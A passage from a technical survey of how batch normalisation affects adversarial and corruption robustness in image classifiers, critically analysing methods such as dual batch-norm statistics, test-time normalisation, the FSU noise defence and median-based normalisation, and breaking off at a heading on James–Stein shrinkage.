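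More generally, they attribute the effect of normalisation to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They think normalisation makes these patterns easier to learn. As evidence, they compared the gradient of the loss at an image with the gradient at a slightly altered copy, and found that the two pointed in less similar directions when the network had batch normalisation. When they trained a ResNet-18 on attacked images alone, batch normalisation affected neither this similarity nor the robust accuracy. This fits their account, because such training already discourages a network from using non-robust features.

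Kong, Liu and colleagues argue in *Why does batch normalization induce the model vulnerability on adversarial images?* that attacks increase the weight of many trivial features and that batch normalisation increases it further. The more recent *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) builds on findings that deeper layers overfit during adversarial training, which suggest that training some layers differently from others could help.

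### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Batch normalisation matters when training mixes clean and attacked images. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet and tested it against 2,000-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a randomly chosen wrong target class for each image. Training on attacked images alone gave 39.2% accuracy, but adding clean images reduced it to 20.9%.

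They then gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean and one for attacked images, while all other weights stayed shared. Accuracy under PGD recovered to 38.3% with the set for attacked images. They explain that the two kinds of image come from different domains, so one set of statistics cannot suit both. In a sample of 20 channels, the stored means and variances were generally larger for attacked images. Group normalisation did just as well, at 39.0%, without needing separate sets.

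The two sets cannot serve as a correction at test time because the network would need to know which images are attacked, and *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that no oracle can tell it. Using the set for attacked images throughout lowers clean accuracy to 64.4%, from 79.3% with the clean set. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) gives up on robustness and classifies with only the clean set, using attacked images as extra training data to improve clean accuracy. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) instead separates the sets only during training and classifies every image with the set for attacked images.

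Each set contains a learned scale and offset as well as statistics, and later experiments separated the two. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) found that separate scales and offsets are enough, even when clean and attacked images share their statistics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested both parts with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These are accuracies under AutoAttack, using the parts for attacked images wherever the network has two versions:

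| What the network keeps separate | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Statistics | 43.0% | 10.6% |
| Scale and offset | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Both | 46.2% | 23.1% |

At the smaller limit, separate statistics during training help almost as much as separate scales and offsets. But the choice of statistics in the finished network made almost no difference at that limit. With a shared scale and offset, accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.0% using the statistics of attacked images and 42.9% using those of clean images. At 16/255, switching from the attacked to the clean statistics reduced accuracy from 10.6% to zero.

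A weak attack can also overstate the robustness of these networks. At a limit of 8/255, the network with nothing separate for clean and adversarial images reaches 49.8% accuracy under 10-step PGD but only 7.0% under AutoAttack, although Xie and Yuille had suggested that mixed training causes no trouble on small datasets or at this limit.

Zhang and colleagues also question the evidence that clean and attacked images form two domains. Xie and Yuille had compared statistics from layers with different scales and offsets, which alter the inputs of every later layer. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scale and offset for both kinds of image, the clean and attacked statistics were close together. The difference was not significantly larger than that produced by random noise of the same size. Since random noise reduces accuracy far less, the shift in batch statistics is unlikely to explain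 why attacks succeed. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* shows a larger difference, but it compares a network trained on clean images with one trained on attacked images, so the weights differ as well as the images.

The most direct evidence on this correction is a brief test by Xie and Yuille, who took a network trained only on clean images and fine-tuned its batch normalisation layers on attacked images. This changes more than replacing the statistics does, since it also adapts the scale and offset, but accuracy under 2,000-step PGD was still 0%. The perturbation limit was eight times the nominal limit Awais and colleagues used on ImageNet, so a smaller benefit at small limits remains possible. Fine-tuning the same layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. The convolutional filters evidently determine whether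 a network can be robust, and normalisation can't make up for filters that respond strongly to perturbations.

### Natural corruptions

The same replacement works well against blur, noise and bad weather. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2021) treats such corruptions as a change of domain and corrects the batch normalisation statistics for it. Schneider and colleagues tested this kind of correction in 2020, and it is now a standard baseline called test-time normalisation.

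*Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a more flexible method. The method stores 101 percentiles of each channel's values on training images, from the minimum to the maximum. At test time it computes the same percentiles for the current batch and maps each one to its stored counterpart, interpolating linearly between them. This corrects the whole shape of the distribution, not just its mean and variance. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity level 3 of 5.

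| Corruption | Stored statistics | Batch statistics | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 46.0% | 64.1% | 64.8% |
| Fog | 46.6% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 27.6% | 45.5% | 48.3% |
| Zoom blur | 35.2% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| Motion blur | 37.7% | 50.2% | 51.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 41.6% | 42.3% | 39.6% |
| Defocus blur | 38.0% | 37.2% | 35.1% |
| Average of 19 corruptions | 41.6% | 53.1% | 54.4% |

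Using batch statistics adds about 18 points for low contrast and about as much for Gaussian noise. Low contrast changes every image in much the same way, and the noise has the same strength in every image. Neither method helps much with Gaussian or defocus blur. Rescaling can't restore detail that a blur has removed, but that doesn't explain why the gains are so much larger for motion and zoom blur.

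Mehrbod and colleagues prove that their method recovers the clean features exactly in a simple network with one hidden layer, given exact percentiles. The proof assumes that the corruption applies a fixed increasing function to each feature, so two images with the same clean value also have the same corrupted value. Batch statistics recover the clean features exactly only if that function is a straight line.

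An attack breaks this assumption because it computes a separate perturbation for each image. If two images have the same value in a channel but belong to different classes, the attack can move their values in opposite directions. In the example with P and Q, the second attack reverses the order of their means. No increasing function can restore the original order, so quantile recalibration would fail there, as batch statistics do.

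If an attack shifts the final channel means by the same amount in every image, the cat class's lead over the dog class also changes by the same amount in every image. This can make the network label cats as dogs or dogs as cats, but an attack that causes both errors at once has to shift images individually. A shared shift in an earlier layer can cause wider damage, as Shu and colleagues showed with much larger changes, and normalising with the batch's own statistics may then help against an attack too. But an attacker who knows about this correction can compute a new perturbation that allows for it, whereas fog and blur don't depend on how the network computes its statistics.

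## Adding noise to each image's channel means and spreads

Normalising a batch by its own statistics rescales the images together but otherwise leaves them as alike as the attack made them. Wang and colleagues propose a defence, Feature Statistics with Uncertainty (FSU), that adds random noise to each image's channel means and standard deviations to spread them out again. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FSU raised accuracy under 10-step PGD from 5.3% to 69.0%. But random noise can't restore information that an attack has removed, and at least part of the rise occurs because perturbations do less damage when the attacker computes them with the noise switched on.

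### The algorithm

FSU is a module with no learnable weights, placed after one of the network's layers. It processes each channel $c$ of a batch as follows.

1. Compute the channel mean $\mu_{b,c}$ and the channel spread $\sigma_{b,c}$ of every image $b$.
2. Compute the spread across images of both, $s_{\mu,c}$ and $s_{\sigma,c}$.
3. Draw two numbers $g$ and $g'$ from a standard Gaussian distribution for each image, and set
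$$\hat\mu_{b,c} = \mu_{b,c} + \alpha\, g\, s_{\mu,c}, \qquad \hat\sigma_{b,c} = \sigma_{b,c} + \beta\, g'\, s_{\sigma,c}.$$
4. Rebuild the feature map with the new mean and spread:
$$\hat z = \hat\sigma_{b,c}\,\frac{z-\mu_{b,c}}{\sigma_{b,c}} + \hat\mu_{b,c}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the noise. Wang and colleagues set both to 1 except when fine-tuning, which makes the formulas identical to those of DSU, the training method for unfamiliar domains described earlier. Unlike DSU, which adds noise only during training, FSU also adds it at test time, both while the attacker computes the perturbation and when the network classifies the perturbed image.

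Suppose four attacked images have channel means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They average 0.5, and their spread across images is 0.224. With $\alpha = 1$, one set of draws gives:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Spread across images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked mean | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.224 |
| Draw $g$ | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | |
| New mean | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.328 |

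The means are now further apart, but image 1 now has a higher mean than image 2, and image 3 a higher mean than image 4. In a batch this small, other noise draws could bring the means closer together. In a large batch, noise with $\alpha = 1$ reliably doubles the variance of the means, so a spread of 0.224 would become 0.316.

The last step is the same operation as in Huang and Belongie's style transfer, but it uses randomly shifted statistics instead of a painting's. All positions in a map share the same two random draws, so the map keeps its pattern unless the new spread is negative. The formula allows a negative spread, which inverts the pattern. In the earlier batch of images P and Q, P's channel spread and $s_\sigma$ are both 1, so P's pattern is inverted whenever $g'$ is below −1, about 16% of the time.

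Wang and colleagues assume that channel means and spreads follow Gaussian distributions across images, which they consider reasonable if the batch is large enough. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the distribution but doesn't make it more Gaussian. The assumption has little effect on the method, however, because FSU centres the noise on each image's own means and spreads. If FSU instead drew new means around the batch average, they would not depend on the image.

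### Whether noise can restore the clean statistics

According to Wang and colleagues, FSU "calibrates" the shifted distributions and recovers characteristics that help with classification. They prove that it increases the variance of the channel means and spreads across images, but any independent noise would do that. They also derive the expected value of a feature after the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat z] = z.$$

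Here $z$ is the attacked feature. On average, then, the noise leaves the attack's shift exactly as it was.

The attack most favourable to FSU is one that only pulls all the means towards their average. Suppose it multiplies each mean's distance from the average by 0.8. The four attacked means above would then have come from clean means of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The table compares noise of strength $\alpha = 0.75$, using the same draws as before, with a correction that multiplies the distances by 1.25.

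| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Spread across images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.280 |
| Attacked | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.224 |
| Attacked, distances times 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.280 |
| Attacked, with noise | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.293 |

In a large batch, this noise restores the clean width exactly, because $0.8^2 \times (1 + 0.75^2) = 1$. But it also makes the means a poorer guide to the clean ones. Before the noise, the attacked means had a correlation of 1 with the clean means, since the attack kept their order and relative distances. If $s$ is the clean spread across images, the correlation after the noise is

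$$\mathrm{corr}(\mu,\hat\mu) = \frac{0.8\,s^2}{s \cdot s} = 0.8.$$

The average squared distance from the clean means rises tenfold, from $0.04\,s^2$ to $0.40\,s^2$. A plot of the distribution can't show this increase, because the distribution has the right width whether the correction multiplies the distances or adds noise.

The same limit applies to any attack. FSU receives only the attacked features, and its random draws don't depend on the true class, so by the data processing inequality its output can't contain more information about that class than its input did. The noise therefore can't help an ideal classifier, but it can still raise the accuracy of a real network, whose classifier isn't ideal.

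Wang and colleagues also present feature maps of attacked digits and photographs, which look clearer in networks with FSU than in those without it, and conclude that FSU helps attacked images recover important features. But within a single map, FSU only multiplies all the values by one number and adds another, so it can't bring back a pen stroke that the attack has erased. Some of the CIFAR-10 maps come from layers before the one where FSU acts at test time, so the test-time noise can't have changed them directly. Either the separately trained weights or weaker perturbations must explain the clearer maps. The sequences that follow a 40-step PGD attack on digits suggest weaker perturbations, since the disturbance keeps growing in the ordinary network but grows much less in the one with FSU.

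The paper's density curves for CIFAR-10 images under the CW attack have a similar problem. With FSU in place, the curves for attacked images lie much closer to those for clean images. But the attack was also working against FSU, so it may simply have moved the images less.

### The variance formula

In a further explanation of why FSU works, Wang and colleagues point out that the noise has the most effect at points that stand out in a feature map. These points tend to carry meaning, and attacks make them harder to distinguish from the background. For a given image, the variance of a rebuilt feature is

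$$\mathrm{var}(\hat z) = \beta^2 s_{\sigma,c}^2\left(\frac{z-\mu_{b,c}}{\sigma_{b,c}}\right)^2 + \alpha^2 s_{\mu,c}^2.$$

The paper's version of this formula swaps the two constants and adds 1 to each factor, giving $1+\alpha^2$ in place of $\beta^2$ and $1+\beta^2$ in place of $\alpha^2$. The extra 1 belongs to a different quantity, the variance over all images in the batch, which includes the differences between them before the noise was added. The mistake shows when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, because the printed formula still gives a positive variance even though there is no noise.

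The algorithm doesn't use this formula, so the error doesn't affect the accuracies. It does affect the paper's variance graphs for handwritten digits, but with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it only doubles every value, so the pattern stays the same. For image P in the batch with Q, the correct variance is $1 + 16 = 17$ at every position, and the printed formula gives 34.

Even with the correct formula, the explanation doesn't work. The whole map shares one draw $g'$, so its contrast is as likely to fall as to rise, and a point with a high variance is as likely to become less distinct as more distinct.

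### Noise just before the final average

For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Wang and colleagues place the test-time noise after the fourth convolutional block of a ResNet-18. In the standard design this is the last block, directly before the final averaging. The average of a rebuilt map is

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\hat z^{i,j} = \frac{\hat\sigma_{b,c}}{\sigma_{b,c}}\cdot\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\left(z^{i,j}-\mu_{b,c}\right) + \hat\mu_{b,c} = \hat\mu_{b,c},$$

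because the distances from the mean add up to zero. The noise on the channel spread therefore has no effect on the prediction, whatever the value of $\beta$. FSU reduces to Gaussian noise on the 512 final channel means.

This noise changes the true class's lead over another class by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\tau = \alpha\sqrt{\sum_c (v_{y,c}-v_{t,c})^2\, s_{\mu,c}^2},$$

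where $v_{y,c}$ and $v_{t,c}$ are again the weights of channel $c$ for the true class and the other class. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, the cat class led by 0.30 before the attack and trailed by 0.06 after it. The weights for the two classes differ by 1.5 in each of the first two channels and not at all in the third. If the spread across images is 0.10 in both of those channels and $\alpha = 1$, then $\tau$ is 0.21. The noise makes the network misclassify the clean photograph about 8% of the time and corrects the attacked one about 39% of the time.

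So noise can help when attacked images lie closer to the decision boundary than clean ones do. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting attacked images, describes them as typically unstable under small perturbations. But FSU scales its noise by the spread across images in the attacked batch, which the attack cut from 0.10 to 0.02 in the earlier example. The noise would then be a fifth as large and would correct the attacked photograph only about 8% of the time.

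Noise added at this point in the network corrects a misclassified image at most half the time, however large the noise is. To correct the image, the noise has to raise the true class's score relative to the leading class's by more than the gap between them, but it is equally likely to shift the difference in either direction.

This gives a way to check what the noise contributes to a reported accuracy. Suppose that a share $q$ of the attacked images would be classified correctly with the noise switched off. The accuracy $A$ with the noise on can be at most $q + (1-q)/2$, so

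$$q \ge 2A - 1.$$

If a network with FSU reaches 69% accuracy under attack, it would classify at least 38% of the attacked images correctly without the noise added at prediction.

### Results after ordinary training

Wang and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on each of the other datasets, using only clean images. The perturbation limit was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start, and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries over part of each step's direction to the next. The multi-step attacks used 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. Each cell gives the accuracy without FSU, then with FSU in training and testing, averaged over ten trials.

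| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | BIM | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 → 99.2 | 13.6 → 90.6 | 0.7 → 90.0 | 0.7 → 81.6 | 0.7 → 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 → 91.6 | 15.6 → 81.1 | 5.4 → 71.8 | 5.4 → 73.1 | 5.3 → 69.0 |
| SVHN | 96.1 → 96.1 | 34.4 → 84.1 | 5.7 → 79.1 | 7.1 → 78.7 | 8.8 → 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0 → 73.0 | 16.2 → 43.5 | 9.1 → 41.7 | 9.3 → 43.4 | 8.3 → 37.0 |

Clean accuracy falls by at most about 1 percentage point. On CIFAR-10, training takes only 5% longer, and the network is much more accurate under FGSM than one trained with TRADES, which scored 68.8% in the same comparison.

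In a separate test on MNIST, a network with FSU only in training had about the same accuracy under FGSM as the ordinary network. Accuracy was much higher when FSU was also active during the attack and the prediction, so the gains don't seem to come from the training. Wang and colleagues find this reasonable, since the training contains no information about attacks.

They chose the layers for FSU by cross-validation on the training images under FGSM, and the best layer for training was often not the best for testing:

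| Dataset | FSU in training | FSU in attack and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | After both pooling layers | After the first pooling layer |
| CIFAR-10 | After the first block | After the fourth block |
| SVHN | After the third block | After the fourth block |
| CIFAR-100 | After the fourth block | After the fourth block |

The CIFAR-10 network therefore had noise added after its fourth block only during testing. Since this noise comes just before the final average, the bound from the previous section applies. Without the noise, the network would still have classified at least 62% of the FGSM images and 38% of the PGD images correctly, compared with 15.6% and 5.3% for the network without FSU. Much of the gain under FGSM, and a good part of the gain under PGD, must come from perturbations that did less damage before this noise was added.

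If training with FSU is as ineffective on CIFAR-10 as it was on MNIST, the perturbations were less damaging because the attacker computed them from noisy gradients. FGSM uses a single gradient, which with FSU depends on one set of random draws. The network makes new draws when it classifies the perturbed image.

PGD computes several gradients, but this version was weak even without noise. Each of its ten steps was a tenth of the limit, so a colour value could move by no more than the limit in total. If the attack starts from a random point, as PGD usually does, a value that moves in the same direction at every step ends, on average, at only three quarters of the limit. Any step in the wrong direction also cancels a step in the right direction. If noise reverses the sign of the gradient in two of the ten steps, a value moves only six tenths of the limit. By contrast, the 20-step attack of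 Mądry and colleagues allowed total movement of five times the limit.

The paper's results for other defences confirm the weakness. Five of the six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD ought to do more damage. A network trained with MAIL-TRADES, a variant of TRADES that gives some training images more weight than others, scored 56.0% under FGSM and 60.8% under 10-step PGD. Its accuracy fell to 51.5% with 20 steps of the same size, and to 50.4% with 100 steps. Ten steps were too few even for this network, which has no randomness, and overstated its robustness by about 10 points.

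Much of FSU's improvement may come from test-time noise in general, rather than from noise on channel statistics specifically. The same comparison includes S-SNN, which adds noise to the features themselves and gets most of the same improvement. Without adversarial training, S-SNN reached 72.4% under FGSM and 65.1% under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.1% and 69.0% for FSU. On CIFAR-100, it reached 40.9% and 33.5%, compared with 43.5% and 37.0%. Wang and colleagues took the S-SNN figures from the original S-SNN paper, so the attacks may differ in detail.

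### Changed decisions

To show that FSU corrects attacked images, Wang and colleagues report how many predictions it changed and what share of those changes went from a wrong class to the right one.

| Test images | Predictions changed | Share of changes from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 7.7% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| SVHN, PGD | 81.7% | 87.4% |
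| CIFAR-100, PGD | 78.2% | 44.0% |

The two sets of predictions must come from different perturbations or from different networks, so they aren't direct evidence that the noise preserves predictions on clean images and corrects those on attacked ones. Under PGD, two thirds of all the CIFAR-10 images went from wrong to right (81.3% of 82.0% is 67%). Noise just before the final average can't do that to fixed images in a fixed network, because it corrects each misclassified image at most half the time.

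The figures are consistent with a comparison between the ordinary network and the separately trained FSU network, each tested on attacks generated against it. On clean MNIST images, for example, 0.71% of predictions changed and 47.9% of those changes were corrections, so 0.34% of images went from wrong to right and at most 0.37% went from right to wrong. If all the other changes were new errors, the net loss would be 0.03 points, close to the 0.04-point difference between the two networks' accuracies.

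If that is how Wang and colleagues made the comparison, the changed decisions mostly reflect the accuracies already given in the earlier table. Two separately trained networks would disagree on some clean images anyway. A better test would be to attack one network, keep the perturbed images, and classify them with the noise on and off.

### Fine-tuning with noise in the attack's direction

FSU can also fine-tune a network that has already had adversarial training. The direction of the noise then depends on the attack instead of being random. For each training image, the procedure computes an attacked version and compares the channel means and spreads of the two. The noise added to a channel's mean is zero or negative if the attack lowered that mean, and zero or positive if the attack raised it. The same rule applies to the channel's spread. The network then trains on the clean image, the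 attacked image and the attacked image with the added noise.

The added noise moves the statistics further from their clean values. Suppose a clean mean of 0.5 falls to 0.4 under attack, the spread across images is 0.224, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Gaussian noise restricted to one side has an average size of 0.8 standard deviations, so the mean falls by a further 0.09 on average, to 0.31, which almost doubles the shift. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the effect to a stronger attack. Fine-tuning with FSU is a form of adversarial training on channel statistics, closer to the AdvBN method of Shu and colleagues than to a correction. FSU also needs the clean image, so it can't work this way at test time.

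They fine-tuned the MAIL-TRADES network for 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data with 15 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to between 52.0% and 53.0% under 20-step PGD, and from 50.4% to between 50.7% and 51.7% under 100-step PGD. They ran each combination once and compared the results with the original network, not with one given 20 more passes of ordinary adversarial training, so some of the gain of about 1 point may come from the additional training.

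Wang and colleagues report that the results depend on $\alpha$ but are fairly stable when $\beta$ changes. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, accuracy under 20-step PGD varied by up to 1.0 point across values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, it varied by only 0.3 points across values of $\beta$ from 0.4 to 1.4. All these runs placed FSU near the classifier. If FSU came directly before the final average, $\beta$ had no effect and the 0.3 points are chance variation between training runs. However, PreAct versions of ResNet usually have another normalisation layer and a ReLU before the average. With those layers in between, the channel spread does influence the averages, so $\beta$ could make a small difference.

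In the abstract of a June 2025 revision, Wang and colleagues claim much larger gains from fine-tuning with FSU, which they report improves the robustness of leading methods by up to 17.13% under AutoAttack and 34.82% under CW. The March version highlighted accuracy under CW with FSU switched on at test time, and its best fine-tuned network gained only 0.3 points under AutoAttack, from 46.8% to 47.1%. It is unclear from the new abstract which models and settings produced the larger gains, or whether the percentages are points or relative improvements. For a network that starts at 46.8%, the 17.13% gain would raise accuracy to 63.9% if measured in points, or 54.8% if relative.

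Either result would be much higher than any in the March experiments, so the gains probably come from a different model, dataset or procedure. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the fine-tuned networks still had noise at test time. If they didn't, the improvement would come from the weights, and random gradients couldn't have weakened the attack.

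## How the other images in the batch affect the correction

Awais and colleagues filled each test batch with 128 attacked images, which is the best case for their correction. A deployed network is more likely to receive a few attacked images among many clean ones. The batch statistics then reflect mostly the clean images, so normalising with them removes little of the attack's shift.

### A partly attacked batch

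Suppose an attack adds $D$ to every value of a channel in a share $p$ of the images. The batch mean moves from $m$ to $m + pD$. After the layer subtracts it, an image with clean channel mean $\mu$ has the mean

$$\mu + D - (m+pD) = (\mu - m) + (1-p)D \quad\text{if attacked},$$
$$\mu - (m+pD) = (\mu - m) - pD \quad\text{if clean}.$$

| Attacked images | Shift left in attacked images | Shift added to clean images |
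|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | (no clean images) |
| Half | $0.5D$ | $-0.5D$ |
| One in 128 | $0.992D$ | $-0.008D$ |

Attacked and clean images stay $D$ apart whatever the proportion of each in the batch. The layer also divides by the batch's standard deviation, which is somewhat larger in a mixed batch, but this shrinks the shift and the differences between classes by the same factor.

Whether the correction helps depends on how much of the shift the network can tolerate. Suppose it classifies an image correctly as long as the remaining shift is at most $0.4D$ in either direction. With stored statistics, it misclassifies only the attacked images, but it misclassifies all of them. With batch statistics, it classifies the attacked images correctly only if they make up at least 60% of the batch, and it then misclassifies the clean ones. If between 40% and 60% of the batch is attacked, batch statistics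 cause it to misclassify every image.

A network that tolerates $0.6D$ does better, and classifies every image correctly when between 40% and 60% of the batch is attacked. But in either case, the correction doesn't fix the classification of any attacked images until they make up a large share of the batch. A single attacked image among 128 keeps more than 99% of its shift, so the correction can fix its classification only if it was just barely on the wrong side of the boundary.

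### The scale of the noise in FSU

FSU depends less on the mixture because it starts from each image's own channel mean and adds noise to it. The other images affect only the scale of the noise, $s_\mu$. If a share $p$ of the images carries the common shift $D$, and the attack chose those images at random, the squared scale becomes

$$s_\mu^2 + p(1-p)D^2.$$

If $D$ equals the clean $s_\mu$, the noise is 12% larger when half the images are attacked and 0.4% larger when one in 128 is.

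If the attack instead makes images more alike, as Wang and colleagues measured, clean images in the batch help FSU. In the earlier cat photograph example, noise scaled to a clean batch corrected the prediction about five times as often as noise scaled to an attacked batch. A single attacked image in an otherwise clean batch would get noise of nearly the same scale as in a fully clean batch.

FSU still needs a batch to estimate that scale. A single image has no spread across images, so FSU would add no noise to it. With Gaussian channel means, the estimate of $s_\mu$ is typically off by about 27% in a batch of 8, 6% in a batch of 128 and 2% in a batch of 1,000, the size Wang and colleagues used in their tests. A scale stored from the training data would avoid this problem and stop other images from affecting the noise.

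### Small batches

Batch normalisation has a similar problem with the mean. If the images are a random sample, the batch mean has a typical error of $s_\mu/\sqrt{B}$, which is 9% of $s_\mu$ for 128 images and 35% for 8. Large feature maps don't reduce this error much, because they add more positions per image rather than more images.

Replacing accurate stored statistics with batch statistics therefore exchanges a shift for a random error. Even in a wholly attacked batch, this reduces the average squared error in the channel mean only if

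$$D^2 > \frac{s_\mu^2}{B}.$$

With a batch of one image, batch normalisation becomes instance normalisation, which removes any class information in the image's channel mean and standard deviation.

### Uneven mixtures of classes

The batch mean also moves when the batch contains classes in unusual proportions, as it may when consecutive camera frames nearly all show the same kind of object. In the earlier example, the first two final channel means were 1.20 and 1.00 for the cat photograph and 1.00 and 1.20 for the dog photograph. The table shows the result when the network subtracts the batch means from these values but skips the division.

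| Batch | Batch means | Cat image's lead for "cat" | Dog image's lead for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cats, 5 dogs | 1.10, 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 cats, 1 dog | 1.18, 1.02 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 10 cats | 1.20, 1.00 | 0 | (no dogs) |

The common class no longer scores highest, even though no image has changed. Real cat photographs differ from one another, so the network would now classify some of those in the second batch as dogs.

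An attack that pushes every image in the balanced batch towards "cat" by 0.08 in each channel also produces batch means of 1.18 and 1.02. Subtracting these means undoes the attack in the balanced batch but introduces errors in the batch of nine cats. Because the means are identical, they can't be used to tell whether a batch has been attacked or simply contains more cats. This limits the correction even against attacks that push images towards a single class, which it handles best.

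Random sampling also makes the mix of classes uneven in small batches. With ten equally common classes, a batch of ten images has no images from a given class 35% of the time. In a batch of 128, a class typically has between 9 and 16 images.

### Influence on other images

Someone who controls some of the images in a batch can change the predictions for the others through the shared statistics. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to this risk. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using the unlabelled images it receives. Its simplest form only replaces the stored statistics with batch statistics, as Awais and colleagues did. Other forms also update the learned scales and offsets.

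The effect on clean images is the $-pD$ term in the first derivation. To change the predicted class of the clean cat photograph, an attacker would have to move the batch means by more than 0.1 in each of the two channels, in opposite directions. This takes a shift of just over 0.5 in each controlled image if the attacker controls a fifth of the batch, and about 13, many times the channel means, if the attacker controls one image in 128. In a real network the influence can build up over many layers, so smaller shifts may be enough. Using stored statistics instead of batch statistics would prevent this influence.

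Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, studied a more selective version, in which the attacker wants only images with a particular mark to receive a chosen class. The attacker knows the original network but can't see other users' images and doesn't know which adaptation method is in use. On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of the marked images, depending on the adaptation method and the mark. Without the attack, at most 4% of the marked images received the chosen class. The adaptation methods in this test also changed scales and offsets, so the shared statistics may not account for the whole effect.

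### Replacing the mean with the median

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) try to limit this influence by subtracting the median $\eta_c$ of all the values in a channel instead of their mean $m_c$. Their layer then divides by the square root of the average squared distance from the median. That average equals $v_c + (m_c - \eta_c)^2$, where $v_c$ is the ordinary batch variance.

A single malicious value can provably move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as they are in the majority. The proof doesn't cover the divisor, which is still an average, so one extreme value can make it arbitrarily large.

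The median also protects little against moderate shifts. Suppose that a channel's values follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and a fifth of the images shift by $D$:

| $D$ | Movement of the mean | Movement of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Park and colleagues plotted the features of malicious images and found that they were close to those of benign images in early layers but far from them in deeper layers. The median should therefore help more in the deeper layers.

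When the attacked images are a minority of the batch, subtracting the median corrects them less well than subtracting the mean. At $D = 5$, the mean leaves them with a shift of 4.0 and the median leaves 4.7. When four fifths of the images are attacked, the median removes more of their shift than the mean does but pushes the clean images further away. A large group of cat images would pull the median towards itself in the same way.

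Park and colleagues tested the layer on a ResNet-26 with batches of 200 images from CIFAR-10-C. The attacker knew the network and the defence, controlled some of the images, and tried to make the network assign one particular benign image to a chosen wrong class. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Malicious images in the batch of 200 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
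| 20 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 80 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

The attacker could change the malicious images without limit. With 40 malicious images and changes limited to 8/255, the rates fell to 58.0% for the mean and 16.1% for the median. Without an attack, the median raised the error rate slightly, from 14.9% to 15.2%.

In a second test, the 40 malicious images were meant to cause errors on all the benign ones. The error rate on the benign images rose to 31.0% with the mean and 22.3% with the median. In a batch of 16 images with about the same malicious share, the rates were 49.9% and 34.8%. Noisier statistics probably account for some of the further increase.

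Using a median for the divisor as well reduced the first attack's success rate to 2.9%, but raised the error rate without an attack to 18.4%. It also raised the error rate on ImageNet-C from 69.6% to 85.1%, so Park and colleagues decided against it.

Park and colleagues also tested giving the current batch less weight, using a running average that starts from the stored statistics and weights the current batch at 20%. With the ordinary mean, this cut the first attack's success rate from 83.9% to 18.2%, about as much as the median did. But when one wholly attacked batch follows clean ones, the layer removes only a fifth of the shift its images share. Any method that reduces a minority's influence on the statistics also reduces how much of that minority's shift the layer can remove.

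The median may protect less than these tests suggest. Its gradient is zero for every value except the median itself, so an attack that relies on gradients through the layer gets little information from them. Nguyen and Nguyen computed their perturbations on the original network, which uses ordinary batch normalisation, and report that about 80% of their attacks still succeeded against the median version. They conclude that the median mainly hides the gradient. Their success rates aren't directly comparable with those of Park and colleagues, whose attack acts on unmarked images rather than marked ones.

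### James–Stein shrinkage

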